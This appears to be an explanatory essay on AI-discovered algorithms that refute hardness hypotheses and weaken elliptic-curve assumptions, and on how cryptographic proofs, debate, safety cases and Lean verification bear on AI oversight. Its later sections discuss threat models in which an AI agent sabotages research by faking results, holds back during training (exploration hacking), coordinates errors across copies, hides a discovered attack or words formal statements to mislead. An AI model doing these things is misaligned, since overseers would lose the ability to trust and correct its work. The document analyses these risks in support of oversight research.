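The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, for some fixed *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in late October. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^(O(*n* log log *n*/√(log *n*))), which refutes the hypothesis because √(log *n*) outgrows log log *n*, so the exponent divided by *n* tends to zero.

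*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method with a small example. Three switches have to obey two rules: at least one of switches 1 and 2 is on, and at least one of switches 2 and 3 is on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both. Counting them would be easier if the rules shared no switches, because the algorithm could count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the results. The algorithm therefore introduces a variable T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with "(1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3". The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the rules share no switches, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, the algorithm works back to the count of 5 at T = 0, where the second rule is the original one.

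The result has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound is a plain exhaustive search, trying every possibility, on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the algorithm in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Dias and Lima examined the constants in the proof and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, it guarantees no improvement over exhaustive search on any input that anyone could write down. These figures apply to OpenAI's algorithms, and a later algorithm might do better.

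Two hypotheses about much easier problems were refuted in the same month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* whole numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm discovered by Claude that lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps even if the old and new algorithms had the same constant factors. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then gave a different algorithm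 and extended the refutation to sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

Faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP show how weak some of the evidence for hardness was, though they don't directly threaten cryptography, which needs problems that take more than polynomial time. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why people believed these hypotheses. For P ≠ NP, he could point out that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. For the other three, he could cite only his own opinion and the fact that many people had failed to find better algorithms. The evidence that any particular hash function is secure is mostly of this weaker kind.

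### Which assumptions survive

The new running time for 3-SAT is still close to exponential. Its exponent is *n*^(1−o(1)), which eventually exceeds *n*^*c* for every fixed *c* below 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes returning to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, stated by Stearns and Hunt in 1990. In its simplest form, the conjecture is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The paper shows that many lower bounds derived from the refuted hypothesis still hold under the older one, with a slightly smaller exponent.

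The natural proofs barrier is safer from the new algorithm because it needs only one generator that resists attacks of 2^(k^δ) steps on a *k*-bit seed, where the constant δ can be as small as 0.01. An attacker could use the algorithm by encoding whether some seed produces a given output as a 3-SAT formula, which usually needs at least one variable per gate of the generator's circuit. Even if the circuit had only a few gates per bit of the seed, the attack would take 2^(k^(1−o(1))) steps, far too many to threaten the barrier.

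With realistic numbers, the attack is much slower than trying every seed. For a generator with a 256-bit seed and 100,000 gates, the formula for the new running time would give about 2^72,000 steps even if the hidden constant were 1 (with natural logarithms, as in OpenAI's paper), whereas there are only 2^256 seeds to try.

The table shows how much faster an algorithm for 3-SAT would have to be to cause more damage.

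| Steps to solve 3-SAT with *n* variables | Status in early December 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(o(*n*)) | Achieved | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false |
| 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for some fixed ε above zero | Open | The Satisfiability Hypothesis would be false |
| 2^(*n*^(o(1))) | Open | No generator would be strong enough for the natural proofs barrier |
| Polynomial in *n* | Open | P = NP, and no hash function would be collision-resistant |

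Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would also require what the third row describes, and that OpenAI's result doesn't come close. The table covers only attacks through 3-SAT. Someone could still break a particular hash function by exploiting its design, without a better general algorithm.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis doesn't imply that secure cryptography exists, because it too concerns the worst case. A separate hypothesis holds that exhaustive search over the variables is essentially the best way to test whether formulas with clauses of any length are satisfiable. It is also still open, according to Brunner and colleagues.

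### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography has fared worse this autumn. Two points on an elliptic curve can be added to get a third. Adding a point P to itself *n* times is quick even when *n* has hundreds of digits. Recovering *n* from P and the result is the *elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem*, and many digital signatures and some succinct arguments depend on this problem being hard.

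The primary paper is *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm*, which Akshima, Renas Bacho and colleagues released at the end of October. It builds on OpenAI's counting method. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, for the Czech site Root.cz, that the algorithm's expected running time is 2^(O(*b*/(log *b*)^(1/4))) for a curve over a *b*-bit prime field. Earlier general methods took about 2^(*b*/2).

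This refutes the belief that the problem takes exponential time, but it doesn't break the curves in use. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the new method would take about 2¹⁵² steps on a 256-bit curve, against 2¹²⁸ for the old one. It would be faster only on curves larger than 65,536 bits. Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, examined a later version that needs no random choices and found that a single step of it would take more computation on a standard 256-bit curve than the entire usual attack.

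A second development may matter more in practice. At the start of December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It didn't publish the discoveries, and officials told reporters there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

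Experts read the advisory differently. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already included the larger curve and the RSA keys that the advisory still allows. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reports an unconfirmed rumour that an attack on an *N*-bit curve now takes about 2^(*N*/3) steps. If so, a 256-bit curve would offer 85 bits of security, and Cook estimates that breaking one key would cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

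None of these results is an attack on hash functions, so a succinct argument that relies only on hashing is in a better position than one that relies on elliptic curves. Valsorda also sees no new concern about the two main post-quantum standards, whose security rests on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). He regards a lattice result published on 1 December as purely theoretical.

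### A named assumption or a higher price

Guan and colleagues argue for avoiding such assumptions altogether. They cite the October results as a sign that AI is putting cryptography under increasing scrutiny, and they doubt that it is prudent to rely on cryptography for scalable oversight. Their argument is stronger here than it would be for online banking, for example, because the possible cheater is an advanced AI model that might find a new attack and tell nobody. The usual evidence that a hash function is secure is that human experts have failed to break it, and this is less reassuring when the prover is better at mathematics than they are.

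Statistical soundness can reduce the honest model's work. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast succinct argument for ordinary computation, and replaced its hash tree with rewinding. The prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. It no longer had to hash anything or encode every record in full. It could also run at 40 bits of security instead of 128, because a cheater gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees. However, the comparison ignores the overhead of saving and restoring the prover's state, which would matter for a large model.

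The main requirement is control over the machine, because without rewinding, statistical soundness requires much longer conversations for some claims. Suppose a model claims that a 3-SAT formula has a solution, which it could prove by sending the solution's *n* bits. Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad proved in 1998 that if a statistically sound protocol exchanges only *b* bits, a randomised program can settle the claim by itself in about 2^(O(*b*)) steps. A protocol that exchanged *n*^0.9 bits would therefore refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis for randomised algorithms. If that hypothesis is true, the conversation has to be nearly as long as the solution, whereas a hash tree needs only a small number of short messages.

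Rewinding avoids this limit, but it relies on the engineering assumption that all of the model's storage is restored. People find flaws in virtual machines far more often than collisions in modern hash functions. The verifier's random choices also have to be unpredictable. If they come from an ordinary pseudorandom generator, a model with enough computing power could predict them, and the protocol would depend on cryptography. A hardware source of randomness solves this.

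The argument for accepting a named assumption is that other people can then use the result. A proof that depends on rewinding the model convinces only whoever did the rewinding, whereas with Micali's version a customer or regulator can check the proof file without access to the model.

Attacks discovered later also do less harm to soundness than to secrecy. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted messages now to read once they can break the encryption. But a verifier who checks a proof today only needs the hash function to be secure today. Finding collisions in ten years wouldn't reverse today's rejections of false claims. Old proof files would lose their value only if nobody could show that they were made before the attack.

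Rewinding seems the better choice for a developer who runs the model in a sealed machine and whose task is robust or needs no human judgement. Everyone else will probably have to accept an assumption, and it makes sense for them to rely on hashing alone and leave a wide margin. Doubling the hash output from 256 to 512 bits roughly doubles the size of each path in the tree, but it raises the number of attempts needed to find a collision by trial and error from about 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶.

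## How much of a safety case a theorem can carry

A developer with a sound protocol still has to argue that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power call a structured argument of this kind, with evidence for each step, a safety case. In 2025 UK AISI published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which separates the steps that a theorem could support from those that need evidence about training, deployment and people.

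### The four claims

The sketch describes an AI agent that does research for an AI company. Staff send questions to an offline datacentre. The agent works there for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a human one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that the agent won't do this rests on four claims.

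| Claim | What mathematics could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible | Good strategies exist that need a feasible amount of computing power | Training finds them, and the agent doesn't hold back |
| An agent that debates well is rarely wrong | A short debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument | People answer well, and examining every argument leads to the truth |
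| The error rate stays low during use | Frequent retraining on accurate rewards limits the total harm from mistakes | The company sets up the retraining correctly, and the agent doesn't interfere |
| So few errors can't cause a disaster | Enough errors for sabotage are unlikely in one run | Sabotage takes that many errors, and separate runs don't coordinate |

The second claim compares debate with a hypothetical procedure: having a person judge every possible line of argument and counterargument, which would take far too long to carry out. Even if a short debate gives the same answers as this procedure, those answers may be wrong. Experts know some things only from long experience and can't justify them step by step. Debaters could also exploit ambiguous words, as in the physics debates, because a person judging one branch of an argument wouldn't see the others.

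UK AISI left some boxes for evidence empty, including one for stability, the requirement that small errors in the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Another was for its hunch that the main threat to training is *exploration hacking*. A model does this when it avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces that strategy. One way to look for exploration hacking is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If Bob can't reduce her reward much, she was probably playing close to her best. But UK AISI concedes that nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

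A commenter on UK AISI's post about the sketch thinks this gap contains most of the problem. Suppose a model knows a secret password and would earn a reward for revealing it. Training could never produce the password by chance, so a complete solution would have to make the model reveal anything it knows that people can check. The commenter considers this nearly as hard as aligning the model, though practical methods may work for less capable models.

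The fourth claim assumes that the agent's errors are independent. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the agent errs on 0.1% of them, and sabotage takes five errors. Independent errors would sabotage about 0.4% of runs. But a dishonest agent could make five errors in every fifth run and none in the others, which would sabotage 20% of runs at the same average error rate. Resetting the datacentre makes this harder, but copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages.

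As with amplification, the proof barriers have no bearing on these gaps.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for not following the practice of safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly written arguments to justify a system after developing it. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most because it specifies the training method and the datacentre as well as the final argument.

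### When the oracle is systematically wrong

If people answer wrongly, a debate theorem still holds, but it guarantees only the verdict that follows from their answers.

Debate can make a rare error decisive. Suppose a lawyer wrongly believes that one of the 900 clauses in a sound contract is void. Checking one clause at random would hit that clause about 0.1% of the time, but Bob can name it every time and win. If the lawyer instead approves a void clause, Bob can't prove that the contract is faulty, and Alice wins with a false claim. Asking the lawyer again doesn't help in either case.

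UK AISI's proposal for avoiding systematic errors lets one debater, Bob, overrule people's answers. If people err on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob chooses a rule that selects at most that fraction. Whenever the debate reaches a selected question, he may replace the person's answer with any answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that holds under every such set of replacements.

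For example, suppose people have judged that 66 of 99 studies support a drug. If Bob may overrule nine of the 99 judgements, at least 57 favourable ones remain, so Alice still has her majority. With the contract, Bob can win by overruling a single clause, so Alice can't prove that any contract is sound. The single-model protocols for robust tasks have the same limitation.

In the example, Bob's allowance applies to the 99 questions in the debate. If it applied instead to all the questions that people normally answer, those 99 would be a tiny share, and Bob could overrule every one of them. A commenter raised this objection using questions about whether computer programs ever stop. Counting only the questions that debaters ask avoids the objection, but people may err on more than a fraction ε of those questions.

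Bob's rule would also be too long to write down. UK AISI suggests asking a saved copy of Bob about each question instead, as in cross-examination. The verifier can then test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

Someone also has to choose ε, even though oversight is needed for questions that have no answer key. One option is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and see how often the original answers were wrong. UK AISI also considers raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. This sets ε by how much caution a developer can accept while keeping the protocol useful, which may be less than safety requires.

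*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds human mistakes into the guarantee. It assumes one limit on how often a check passes a false claim in each round, and another on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets through one round at most 15% of the time and through three rounds at most about 0.34% of the time. But the limits must hold whatever was said in earlier rounds, since the model's answers influence the next question. A model that can lead people into situations where they usually err would break this condition.

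### How well people judged debates in 2026

Two experiments from October 2026 tested human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty. In 64 of the 68 debates, the experimenters had rewritten only one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies.

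The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. The experimenters kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge and told the models which tactics to use. The result therefore shows that rhetoric can sway people even when an opponent gets to reply, but not how often trained debaters would learn to do this.

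People were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so this compares one pair of stories with another, and the gap may exist because one pair was harder. If speaking order did cause the gap, it looks like a larger problem than the rhetoric.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The study recruited 507 people for several set-ups, with questions about little-known science and technology. In the main one, people chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group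 started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have been a return to that level.

Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident people, and reached 65.3% accuracy. If each person were right 57.6% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of about 230 people would be right 99% of the time, but shared errors would make the gain smaller.

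The problem of correlated errors is extreme for AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.95 between the errors of copies of the same Qwen3 model, which means that seven votes carry about as much information as one.

In both experiments with people, each person judged a whole debate, while in doubly-efficient debate the judge checks only a single disputed step, which should be easier. The experiments therefore don't match the theorems exactly, but both are evidence against assuming that a human judge is reliable just because an opponent can object.

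A third experiment tested whether the verifier carries out its check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the solver's side. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked solutions much less often when it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a theorem assumes that the verifier always carries out its check.

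### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems. A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and verifies every step by fixed rules. As with any short proof of a claim in NP, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. Human judgement is needed only to decide what to prove.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether the speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof and that agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. No person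 could have supervised all that work, but nobody had to, because another model translated the proof into Lean, where anyone can rerun the check. The translation and the first check took 17 hours in total.

This leaves open whether the formal statement is the intended one. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements, which Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* writes out in Lean. Two are about flows that always stay smooth, and two are about flows that break down. OpenAI proved both statements about breakdown, for a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth external force. That resolves the prize problem, but it doesn't settle whether a flow can break down with no force acting on it.

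Formal statements can also contain mistakes. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) records that Kim Morrison questioned an earlier Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Its final claim was that a given problem, with its initial conditions already specified, either has a smooth solution or breaks down. This is much weaker than the prize question, and if "breaks down" merely means that no smooth solution exists, the claim is true by logic alone. The *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns that its statements of two other prize problems are incomplete and not valid targets.

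Commenters on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) consider a misstated theorem more likely than a bug in Lean, though one commenter thinks a swarm of AI agents might find a bug and exploit it. Running the proof through several independently written checkers would make such an exploit harder.

Machine checking works for oversight only if someone can state the claim formally. People can do this for a statement about fluids, but nobody knows how to do it for the claim that a research paper isn't misleading.

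### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a programme for obtaining guarantees of this kind for AI systems that act in the world. It requires a formal model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that, in this model, the AI system keeps the probability of unacceptable outcomes below a stated limit.

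The main argument for this programme is that testing can't establish the safety of a very capable system. Tests cover only the situations someone tried, and an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. A proof covers every situation in the world model, and the AI can't invalidate it by being clever. AI systems could also do most of the modelling and proving, leaving people to check the model and the specification.

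Critics reply that the world may differ from the model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The developer can then promise only that the risk is below about 1%, which is 10,000 times the proved figure. People are especially hard to model, so an AI that could persuade its operators to change its instructions might easily fall outside the model.

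Supporters could answer that a wrong model can still be useful if its limits are known. Irving argues this in the discussion of UK AISI's post on formalising part of a subject to reduce the need for human answers. Newton's physics is wrong at very high speeds, but engineers know the conditions under which it has been tested. An AI system could similarly decline questions outside a theory's tested range. Another participant objects that nobody can describe such a range for formal theories of rational choice, several of which looked good until examined more closely. Formal guarantees therefore seem most realistic for narrow systems, such as a chemical plant's controller, whose surroundings engineers already model well.

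Other researchers see theorems mainly as a way to design protocols and expose assumptions. For example, the theory of prover-estimator debate identified stability as a condition, and writing the debate safety case sketch then made it obvious that nobody had evidence that it held. Researchers can now test whether realistic arguments are stable, which is a much clearer task than testing whether debate is "safe".

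A supporter of guaranteed safety can object that a list of assumptions doesn't tell a developer whether to use the system. If most of the difficulty lies in exploration hacking and human error, the theorem supports only a small part of the safety case, and its precision may make the rest look stronger than it is. UK AISI acknowledges that its sketch doesn't yet provide a strong argument for safety, and proposes combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. Treating the theorem as one piece of evidence suits debate better at present than seeking a guarantee, because human judgement is the part of the protocol that nobody can specify formally.

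### What cheap proofs change

Proofs have become much easier to produce this year. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in and verifying the details of his papers' proofs. Models now find the proofs themselves. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, around the beginning of September, drew little attention, according to Computational Complexity.

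This strengthens the case for guaranteed safety wherever a full specification is possible. The debate sketch needs a sealed datacentre that resets properly, and the rewindable protocols need a verifier that restores all of the model's storage. Developers could specify much of this software formally and have AI prove that it works. They could also check the theory of oversight, and perhaps catch mistakes like the one in the earlier version of the prover-estimator theorem.

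Proofs that are easy to produce can also help people find bad specifications. If a model quickly proves that an empty program satisfies a specification, the specification is probably missing a requirement.

*July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) warned that investment in Lean wouldn't improve AI security unless people directed the tools at real security problems. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't provide evidence about whether a model held back in training or whether people judge its arguments well.

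They do increase the number of formal statements that somebody has to read. Reservoir's *Complexitylib*, a Lean library for complexity theory, has the motto "Statements you can audit, proofs you don't have to." Auditing a statement requires knowing the formal language well enough to notice what is missing. If an untrusted model writes both the statement and the proof, a person still has to judge whether the statement means what they intended, and the model may have worded it to mislead them.
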